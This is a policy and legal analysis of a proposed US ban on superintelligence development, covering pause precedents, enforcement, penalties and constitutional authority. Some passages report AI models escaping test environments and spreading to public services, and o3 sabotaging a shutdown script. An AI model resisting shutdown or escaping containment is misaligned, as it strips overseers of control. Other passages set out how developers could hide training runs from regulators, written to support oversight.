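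The justices did not have to decide how long such a halt could last, and California's was still in force as of 2025. The state's only working nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, was already under construction when the legislature acted. In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to start collecting nuclear waste by January 1998, and later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site. Nevada's politicians fought the plan, the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, and Congress stopped funding it.

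Wisconsin had a similar law, which its legislators repealed in 2016 without waiting for a disposal site. Open-ended pauses seem to end when politicians change their minds rather than when the condition is met. The condition in the Sanders–Casar bill is easier to meet, because a willing government can create a department and write rules without a technical breakthrough or a state prepared to take dangerous waste. But the California case shows the risk of a condition that depends on people the pause doesn't hurt, since federal officials had no particular reason to hurry on behalf of California's utilities.

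### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists give a virus new abilities. The pause covered work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible among mammals through the air. Officials also asked scientists with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily. Researchers had alarmed biosecurity experts three years earlier by making bird flu spread between ferrets, and safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 revived the concern.

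The administration set out a process for ending the pause. A contractor would analyse the risks and benefits, an advisory board would make recommendations, and the government would adopt a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. The board reported in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance that let an agency lift the pause for its own grants once it had adopted a suitable review system. The Department of Health and Human Services did so on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) resumed funding that day.

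The pause lasted three years and two months, even though the agencies already had budgets, leaders and scientific staff. They were also writing a funding policy, which involves fewer legal steps than a binding regulation. A new department that had to hire its experts first would probably need longer to write rules of similar difficulty.

The delay was easier to bear because the head of a funding agency could let a project continue if it was urgently needed for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the director of the NIH, told *The New York Times* that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that his agency had later exempted ten. The published descriptions of the Sanders–Casar pause mention no such exception. An exception for urgent security repairs would at least solve the problem of retraining released models, though companies would have a strong incentive to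 describe ordinary improvements as repairs.

The review system that ended the pause was narrow. Officials sent only a handful of projects through it in the next five years, and in 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended a much wider scope. In May 2025, Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. The policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September without one.

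The 2014 pause is a limited precedent for AI because it applied only to federal grants. Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so an equivalent pause on AI grants would barely affect that work.

### The 1984 hazardous-waste law

Congress was stricter in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. Its members distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which under President Reagan had been slow to regulate the dumping of toxic waste. They therefore wrote bans on burying untreated hazardous waste into the statute and gave the EPA a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards. A company could keep burying waste that met a standard. Under a type of clause that lawyers call a hammer, companies could not bury a waste at all if the EPA had set no standard for it by the final deadline.

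| Type of waste | Deadline | If the EPA set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban |
| First two-thirds of the remaining listed wastes | August 1988 and June 1989 | Burial allowed in better-built sites if no practical alternative existed |
| All listed wastes | May 1990 | Ban |

The EPA published its rule on solvents and dioxins one day before the ban would have taken effect. Delay had milder consequences for the next two groups of wastes, and the agency left many of them without standards at first, then dealt with them by May 1990, when the full ban was due. Because the agency and the law were the same in each case, the contrast is good evidence that officials act faster when inaction has a severe and automatic result. Manufacturers, who might have lobbied for delay under an ordinary law, had good reason to want the EPA to finish. But the speed made the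 last rule worse, and in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of it as too weak.

The Sanders–Casar bill also makes prohibition the result of inaction. But the 1984 bans were set to take effect on dates known in advance if the agency, which had existed for 14 years, did not act. The AI pause would start before its regulator was operating.

### How politicians could prolong the pause or end it cheaply

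Whether a president would want to delay creating the department depends on his view of AI. Trump opposes both a slowdown and a new regulator. His officials co-hosted G20 talks that produced principles in early September advising against new AI-specific regulators, according to the trade publication Forkast. The bill would force him to accept one or the other, since the companies could not resume until he had built the department. He would probably build it quickly, with a friendly secretary and lenient rules. A president who wanted AI stopped permanently could leave the department unfinished.

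The Senate can also delay a regulator's work by not confirming its leaders. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to police lenders, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any director until Congress weakened the agency. Without a director, the bureau could use the powers it had inherited from other regulators, but not its new powers over payday lenders and other firms outside banking. Senators can no longer filibuster such nominees, but a simple majority can still refuse to hold a vote. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had too few members to decide cases.

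A law that creates a department doesn't by itself fund it, so members of Congress who lost the vote on the bill could still try to block the department's funding in the annual spending negotiations. The CFPB avoids this problem by drawing its budget from the Federal Reserve, but its own leaders can still halt its work. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told employees to stop most work and declined to request the next instalment of funds. If the AI pause lasted until a new department was fully staffed, a president could prolong the pause in the same way, and could dismiss a secretary who objected.

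Ending the pause with weak rules would be easier still. The sponsors' summaries list clear rules and a review process as requirements but give no minimum standard for either. A secretary could issue a two-page rule under which companies describe their plans and the department approves them within a week. Opponents could challenge the rule in court as arbitrary, but they would first have to show that it harmed them personally, which is difficult when the harm is a small chance of a global disaster.

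If a judge struck down the regulator's rules two years after the pause ended, it is unclear whether the pause would return and make work already under way illegal. The same problem arises under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a new regulation by a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the president's veto. A cancelled rule is treated as if it never took effect, and the agency may not issue another that is substantially the same. Opponents of AI could therefore use the act to restore the pause and make it harder to end. To prevent this, Congress would need to specify the minimum content of the rules and what happens to existing projects if the rules are struck down or cancelled.

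### How long the department might take

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) are useful comparisons because Congress created both in response to a crisis. The table measures time from the day the president signed each law. For DHS, it uses the rules for approving anti-terrorism technologies, whose makers then receive protection from lawsuits. For the CFPB, it uses the main mortgage rules, which require lenders to check that borrowers can repay.

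| Step | DHS (law of November 2002) | CFPB (law of July 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency opens | 2 months | 12 months |
| Senate-confirmed head | 2 months | 36 months |
| Rules issued | 11 months, as interim rules | 30 months |
| Final rules in force | About 3½ years | 3½ years |

The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly because it absorbed 22 existing bodies with about 170,000 employees. An AI department would inherit much less, mainly a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and specialists scattered across other agencies. It would also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is therefore the closer comparison, although President Obama bypassed the Senate after about 17 months by appointing a director during a recess.

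The pause might last about a year if the president and the Senate both wanted the department to succeed and interim rules were enough to end the pause. If ending it required ordinary rules, two and a half to three and a half years is more realistic. It would last longer if either the president or the Senate obstructed the process. Even a year is a long halt for an industry that releases new models every few months.

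Companies would then have to wait for individual approvals. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote rules for the security of chemical plants in 2007, and six years later the Government Accountability Office estimated that DHS needed another seven to nine years to review the plants' security plans. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an AI department would have far fewer reviews to do, but each would be harder.

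The pause could also weaken over time, because nobody could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved until a secretary took office. If the post stayed empty for 18 months and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could use about 1.9 × 10^24 operations to match what 10^25 achieve today. Algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers couldn't try their ideas on the largest models, but work on smaller ones would continue.

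### Deadlines, interim rules and lawsuits

A fixed end date is the simplest protection against an endless pause. If the law ended the pause after 24 months whatever happened, companies could plan around it and a hostile president could not prolong it. But this would reverse the incentives, because companies that disliked the coming rules would only have to delay them for two years and could then train as they pleased. An end date is safer if the licensing requirement outlasts the pause, though then someone has to be ready to issue the licences.

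Congress could instead set a deadline for the rules. Agencies often miss deadlines that have no consequence. By July 2013, according to the law firm Davis Polk, financial regulators had missed about 60 per cent of the deadlines that had passed under the law that created the CFPB. The bureau's mortgage rules were an exception. Congress had provided that, if they weren't ready by 21 January 2013, the statute's own requirements would bind lenders directly, and the bureau issued the main rule on 10 January. By contrast, it took nearly 13 years to issue a rule on small-business lending data, for which Congress had set no date. The bureau had its own reasons to put mortgages first after the housing crash, so the deadline and its consequence don't explain the whole difference.

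Interim rules would shorten the pause most. In October 2006 Congress gave DHS six months to issue interim rules on chemical plants, and DHS published them the following April. Congress could have an existing department issue interim rules for AI, or write basic requirements into the law itself, such as outside testing and advance notice of large training runs. These would apply until the new department replaced them. The requirements would be crude, and a department busy with other work might enforce them badly, but the length of the pause would no longer depend on the politics of creating a cabinet department.

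The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, relies on an existing department. The energy secretary would have 90 days to start an AI testing programme and 360 days to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, according to the policy tracker PRIA. The programme would end after seven years. According to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the programme's tasks include informing "regulatory options" with the data it collects, so legislators would have test results before they designed a permanent regulator. The bill would not pause development in the meantime, whereas a pause is central to the Sanders–Casar approach.

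When an agency is late, people can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that judges can compel only a specific step that the law requires. An AI company could therefore sue over a missing safety rule but not over general slowness. If Congress has set no deadline, judges usually apply the test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). They ask whether the delay is reasonable, whether human health is at stake, who suffers, and what other work the agency would have to put aside. Courts have often tolerated delays of several years under this test, so a suit would be of little use early in the pause. The suit would be much stronger if the law set a deadline.

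Even a company that won in court might gain little, as the Yucca Mountain dispute shows. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review of the site, which the commission had dropped despite a legal deadline. The commission spent most of its remaining funds, roughly $11 million, on the review and finished its safety report in early 2015, but could not complete licensing because Congress provided no more money. A judge could order an AI secretary to finish overdue rules, but could not make the president nominate a secretary, the Senate confirm one or Congress fund the department. Only requirements that take effect without a secretary, such as interim rules in the statute, would deal with those failures.

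## How a ban would be enforced

Once its rules were in place, the department would approve and monitor individual training runs day to day. Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, 31 times the threshold in the House bill. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $430 million.

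### One training run, from plan to shutdown

The company would first submit a pre-development plan. A useful plan would give the number and location of the chips, the size of the model, the amount of training data and the test results that would make the company stop. Officials could check some of this by arithmetic. If the company declared a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it would need only about 2 per cent of the computing it had booked, and officials should ask what the rest was for. They could not check the company's forecast of the model's abilities this way.

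This work requires engineers who have run large training projects. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, so Congress would probably have to let the department pay more. The department could charge the companies for this, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry it regulates. No federal law now requires developers to file such plans. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

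The company would also need the charter that Stan describes, which is in effect permission to operate at all. Officials would have to judge whether the company could protect its model from theft and whether its managers would halt a training run that was going wrong, with no agreed safety standard to apply. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a damaged reactor core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and the NRC uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a model that doesn't exist yet, so officials wouldn't know how much risk remained after the company's precautions.

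During the 90 days, the company would regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors could test these for the abilities the bill forbids if they had secure access to the model's parameters and enough computing power of their own. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the department could do the same at AI laboratories.

Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips were training the approved model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the parameters it was working on. The developer would hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. They could check just a sample of the chips. If a secret project used 3 per cent of them, inspecting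 100 at random would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent. The method depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with, and no regulator has used it on a frontier run.

Testing before release is the part of the system that already exists, at least on a small scale. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models that companies volunteer, and the Energy Department's laboratories have the classified knowledge to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. Outside testers could take on some of the work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "independent verification organization" among the defined terms in a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. But the Commerce Department center can't block a release, while the Sanders–Casar bill would make companies wait for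 approval before releasing a model.

The escapes of summer 2026 happened during testing, so the department would also need rules for test environments, and inspectors who understood network security well enough to find vulnerabilities in those environments.

If a model turned out to be dangerous, the department could order the company to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. Engineers can quickly disconnect a model on the company's own servers, but containing one that has already got out is harder. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's system reached Hugging Face and four other publicly available services. To respond to a case like that, officials would need staff on call at all hours and a quick way to obtain other companies' records.

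Destroying a model means deleting every copy. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Requiring a sworn statement is reasonable when a company fears perjury charges, but it can't prove that no employee kept a copy. The Constitution may also limit the government's power to destroy a company's property.

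### How officials might notice a hidden run

A company could try to avoid all this by training in secret. How easily it could hide a run depends on the run's size. The table assumes the same chips and rental price as before, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the actual numbers of chips and megawatts could be several times lower.

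| Training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. A company could hardly hide a project of that size from its electricity supplier. A run at the legal threshold would be much easier to hide, because it would draw less than a quarter of the 20 megawatts at which Sanders's data-centre bill starts to cover some sites. Power use also shows only that a data centre is busy, since the same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions.

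Chip sales would give earlier warning, because a few companies design nearly all the advanced chips. Congress is considering the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, which would require a licence for the export, re-export or "in-country transfer" of certain chips. In export law, an in-country transfer happens when goods change hands within a foreign country, so officials could not use the licences to find out which Americans owned chips. A ban would also need a domestic register of chip owners.

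Smugglers can get chips past even strict controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many chips, if they matched the ones in the table and worked together, could complete more than 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. One remedy is to have chips answer a timed signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would reveal that a chip had moved to another continent, but not what it was computing.

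Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long. Thousands of linked chips running near full capacity for weeks look like a training run, while a chatbot's load usually rises and falls over the day with its users' activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models. Enforcing a ban would require similar reports about American customers, as well as another source of information about companies that own their data centres, as several of the leading developers do.

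Employees might be the most useful source of information. They can explain what a project is for, which is hard to learn from electricity bills. A frontier run involves many specialists, and the *Los Angeles Times* report of laboratory staff endorsing the bill suggests that managers couldn't count on all of them to stay silent. Congress could offer rewards for reporting violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases, and a separate law offers up to $500,000 for information about illegal nuclear material or weapons.

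#### Small clusters, foreign laboratories and released models

A developer could avoid attention by splitting a training run across many sites. The chips in a run normally exchange data constantly, which favours putting them in one building. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In their tests with eight groups, this cut communication about 500-fold. If a developer spread the 3,200 chips in the table's first row across 32 sites, each site would draw about 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets. But the largest public demonstrations have been much smaller than a frontier run. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents in 2024 using about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth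 of the threshold.

American inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory in China or the United Arab Emirates, so restricting work abroad depends mainly on treaties and export controls. But the bill would apply to foreign models once they entered the United States, because it would forbid acquiring or distributing superintelligence as well as developing it, Tom's Guide reports. To enforce that against individuals, officials would need to know what people download, which would require far more surveillance than inspecting a few large data centres.

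Fine-tuning would be the hardest activity to detect. The hospital in the earlier example would need about 17 chip-hours to retrain a released model on its medical notes, which would cost roughly $33 in rented computing. Neither an electricity company nor a chip seller would notice. The department could still require cloud companies to look for copies of known models, but someone with their own chips could avoid the check. A pause that covers fine-tuning would therefore depend largely on people obeying it voluntarily.

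### The penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill

The bill's prison terms seem aimed at people who make decisions. Tom's Guide describes the defendants as "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law, and reports a maximum sentence of 20 years, along with fines. An executive who read a warning that a model might violate the ban and let training continue could be guilty, while one who had no reason to expect the problem probably would not be.

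If that description is accurate, an ordinary engineer might not face prison for work done under orders. This would help enforcement, because engineers could report a violation without confessing to a serious crime. It would also make managers responsible for their company's decisions. The penalties reportedly also include a 10-year exclusion from the industry, which might deter a well-paid executive more reliably than a long prison sentence that a jury may hesitate to impose.

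Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. The sponsors call the heaviest penalty the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains the term as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Losing an AI charter would hurt a company such as Google, which could still sell advertising, much less than one that sells only AI.

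Prosecutors may be reluctant to destroy a large company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors afterwards more often used agreements that let companies pay fines and reform under supervision. Losing a valuable model may therefore be a more credible threat than dissolution, and it would remove the benefit of breaking the law.

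#### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The sponsors themselves compared the 20-year maximum with penalties for nuclear-weapons offences, although Landes attributes the comparison to press coverage. In the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office, they call the maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons".

The Atomic Energy Act is much harsher than the bill, which sets a maximum of 20 years in prison. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison, plus a fine of up to $2 million. The bill's maximum does match the penalty for a different federal crime, helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

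Training an advanced model without permission is more like running a reactor without a licence. The Atomic Energy Act punishes wilful violations with up to 10 years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The bill would set a stricter maximum and would also punish reckless violations. The same maximum would apply to someone who tries to build superintelligence and someone who breaks the pause by fine-tuning an existing model, though the sponsors' comparison fits the first better.

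### Testing, stop orders and kill switches

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, relies on compulsory testing. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The threshold is 10^26 operations, so the bill would cover the example run but not one of 10^25 operations.

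Testers would look for signs of an "adverse AI incident", which, according to Congress Docket's summary, includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming behaviour and attempts at any of these. Because attempts count, testers could act on a failed escape. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it, so the threshold would be slower to update than the one in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

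The minimum fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, which is less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Such a company might pay the minimum and carry on if it expected a large enough advantage, although a court could impose more. The same fine could bankrupt a start-up within weeks. The testing programme has some further Republican support. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office includes an Energy Department programme with the same name, in a package that also covers children's safety online.

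The commerce secretary's power to stop a company under the Frontier Act would depend heavily on what "imminent" means in "imminent catastrophic risk". If it means that disaster is hours away, the order may come too late. Mine-safety law has a more useful definition, which lets federal inspectors order miners out when a hazard could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. By that standard, the commerce secretary could stop a training run if the company had no reliable way to contain the model, even if nobody could say when it might escape.

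The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown switch, which is useful only if the model can't tamper with it. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. A control that cuts the power or the network from outside would be safer than software the model can edit. Neither kind of switch can stop copies that other people have already downloaded, so the requirement suits models that stay on a company's own servers.

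These narrower designs may have better prospects. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments.

### Whether enforcement is possible

Some opponents argue that no ban could work. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* relays the argument that superintelligence is an evolving form of knowledge, which the United States can no more outlaw than it can mathematics. Supporters can reply that a frontier model also requires chips, electricity, specialists and money, and that few organisations have enough of all four. In the release published by the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors describe AI companies as investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

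The reply is convincing for the largest projects. Few organisations can spend $1.4 billion on computing for one training run, and those that can have known addresses, large electricity bills and executives who would fear prison. The reply is much weaker at the bill's threshold, where $14 million would pay for the chips. Thousands of companies could afford that, though far fewer have the expertise. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

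How much evasion a ban can tolerate depends on its purpose. If the aim is to slow the industry, officials can succeed by controlling the few biggest developers, even if some smaller ones cheat. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that a single superintelligent system could cause, one successful evasion might be enough for the ban to fail. The leading companies would still be the most likely to build such a system first, so controlling them would delay it.

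That time is limited. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $1.4 billion to train today will cost $14 million in a little over four years, even if chips get no cheaper. Officials would then have to watch thousands of potential developers instead of a handful, unless they had found another way to control the technology.

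## Which powers Congress and the president have to impose a ban

Congress can pass a law only under a power the Constitution gives it. For a ban on AI development, the obvious source is the commerce power, which lets Congress regulate trade with foreign nations and among the states. This power easily covers the leading developers, because they sell their models nationwide and buy chips and electricity on national markets. It is harder to apply to a developer who trains a model privately and never sells it.

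### The commerce power and private training runs

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) is the closest precedent. Angel Raich and Diane Monson used home-grown cannabis for medical reasons, as California law allowed, and federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants. The women argued that cannabis that was never sold and never left the state was not interstate commerce. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that judges should consider home growers as a class, and that Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that together they affected the national market. He relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), in which the Court let the government penalise a farmer for growing extra wheat to use on his own farm.

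The same reasoning covers most private training. A company that trains a model for its own use no longer needs to buy one, just as the farmer no longer needed to buy wheat. A model can also reach the market more easily than cannabis, since one employee can copy it onto a portable drive. Since *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court has let Congress regulate commerce for noncommercial reasons, so it would be a weak objection that the sponsors' goal of preventing a catastrophe has little to do with trade.

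Suppose a university trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations on its own computers to study how neural networks learn. It sells nothing, publishes no copy of the model and deletes it afterwards. Its lawyers would cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because doing so was not an economic activity and its effect on the national economy was too remote. They would say that research is education, not commerce.

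The government would probably still win. At the rental prices used earlier, the computing for the run would cost about $17 million, and the chips almost certainly came from another state or country. In his separate opinion in *Raich*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress may regulate even non-economic local activity if its wider regulation of a market would otherwise fail. A ban might fail in this way if universities could train without limit, because companies could pay for the research and hire the researchers afterwards.

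The government's case is weaker against a student whose small model, trained on one campus computer, turns out to have a precursor capability. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by reading the law narrowly. The Supreme Court did this in *Bond v. United States* (2014), when it refused to apply a chemical-weapons law to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover.

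Drafters can lower the risk by mentioning commerce in the prohibition. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids deploying an untested system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The long title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) similarly refers to development and deployment in interstate and foreign commerce. Such wording can also leave a gap, because a laboratory that used a model only for its own research might say that it had never deployed the model in commerce. A company would automate AI research through this kind of internal use. A ban could instead cover any model trained on chips that have crossed a state or national border. Congress fixed the school gun law this way after *Lopez*, limiting it to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce.

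### Whether a secretary may move the compute threshold

Congress often lets an agency fill in the details of a law, which lawyers call delegation. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), courts have asked whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and since 1935 the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for giving an agency too much discretion.

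In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a delegation of power to the Federal Communications Commission by 6–3, though opponents of delegation had hoped for a stricter rule. Congress had told the commission to collect money from telecommunications companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law contained no cap, and the commission reset the rate every quarter. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, but need not state a number. The law met this test because the commission could collect only what was "sufficient" for programmes that Congress had described.

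A secretary who adjusts the compute threshold every year has a similar task. The Standard reports the annual adjustment in the House bill but mentions no criterion for it. An instruction to keep the threshold at the level where precursor capabilities begin to appear would almost certainly satisfy the Court. Without such an instruction, the secretary could raise or lower the threshold at will. A court might find enough guidance in the rest of the bill, but challengers would have a better argument than those in the telephone case had.

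Each time the secretary lowered the threshold, some lawful projects would become crimes, but Congress can delegate the power to do this. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". That law required advance notice and listed factors to consider. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court added that an agency needs more guidance when its power is broader. A secretary who could cut the threshold a thousandfold could regulate much of the software industry, so limiting each year's change, perhaps to a factor of ten, would make the law easier to defend in court. That limit would still allow the two-thirds cut needed to offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency.

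Other bills leave the decision with Congress. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, set a threshold of 10^26 operations and required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. This avoids the delegation problem, but the threshold would be out of date for long periods.

Congress could not copy the part of California's nuclear law that lets either house of the state legislature reject the Energy Commission's finding. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override an official's decision only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president.

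### Who decides what "superintelligence" means

Suppose the department concludes that a new model exceeds human performance in most domains and orders the company to destroy it. The company sues, arguing that "human" means the best specialists, whereas the secretary compared the model with typical adults. Until 2024 a judge would have applied *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* that year in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, but they must decide for themselves which reading is best.

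The secretary therefore could not rely on stretching the definition of superintelligence to strengthen the ban, or on narrowing it until no model qualified. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could often replace its predecessor's reading of a statute with another reasonable one. Now, once the Supreme Court had settled what "most domains" means, only Congress could change it. This would give companies certainty, but the Court's reading might fit the technology poorly a few years later.

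The department would have more freedom to decide factual questions, such as whether a model outperforms people at chemistry. Judges usually uphold an agency's technical findings if the agency has explained them reasonably. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on such judgements. Many disputes over particular models would therefore depend on the quality of the department's tests.

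Congress could also expressly authorise the secretary to define a term. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would then check only that the secretary had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. This authority would be most useful for the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, which Reason quotes from the definition of a precursor trait. Without it, if officials treated long-term memory as another forbidden trait, a judge would decide whether the phrase covers it. Courts owe no deference to prosecutors' reading of a criminal law, and they resolve serious doubts in the defendant's favour.

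A president's choice of words would not change the ban's scope. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for now, and that only Congress can change that definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives the definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This would include an ordinary spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. If Congress adopted one, the drafters of a ban would have to keep their own term clearly separate to avoid confusion.

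### What a president could do without a new law

A president would need authority from the Constitution or a statute to order a pause. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because he had neither. Declaring a national emergency would not be enough, since a declaration only activates powers that Congress has already attached to emergencies. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, but a later president could revoke it and look for authority in three existing laws.

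#### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Chief Justice John Roberts summarised its conditions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case on Trump's tariffs. The president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The Treasury has already used the act on AI, with a rule that took effect in January 2025 and barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

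The act would be hard to apply to domestic training. An American-owned company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas is neither a foreign threat nor foreign property. A president could cite the broad phrase "any interest" and point to foreign shareholders, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. But he would still have to explain why the danger came from abroad, and a developer with no foreign investors could continue training.

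Congress has also exempted "information or informational materials," in any format, from the president's power over imports and exports under the act. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exemption to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. Developers could argue that a model's parameters are information too, especially if anyone can download them for free. The government would reply that a model is a working tool and that the exemption does not cover some export-controlled goods.

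This dispute matters most for foreign models that Americans download and American models that developers publish abroad. Training inside the United States involves no import or export, so the exemption would not protect it. After the attempt to restrict TikTok failed in court, Congress passed a law specifically about TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously.

#### Defence production

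The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies. It lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023 to require companies to report large training runs.

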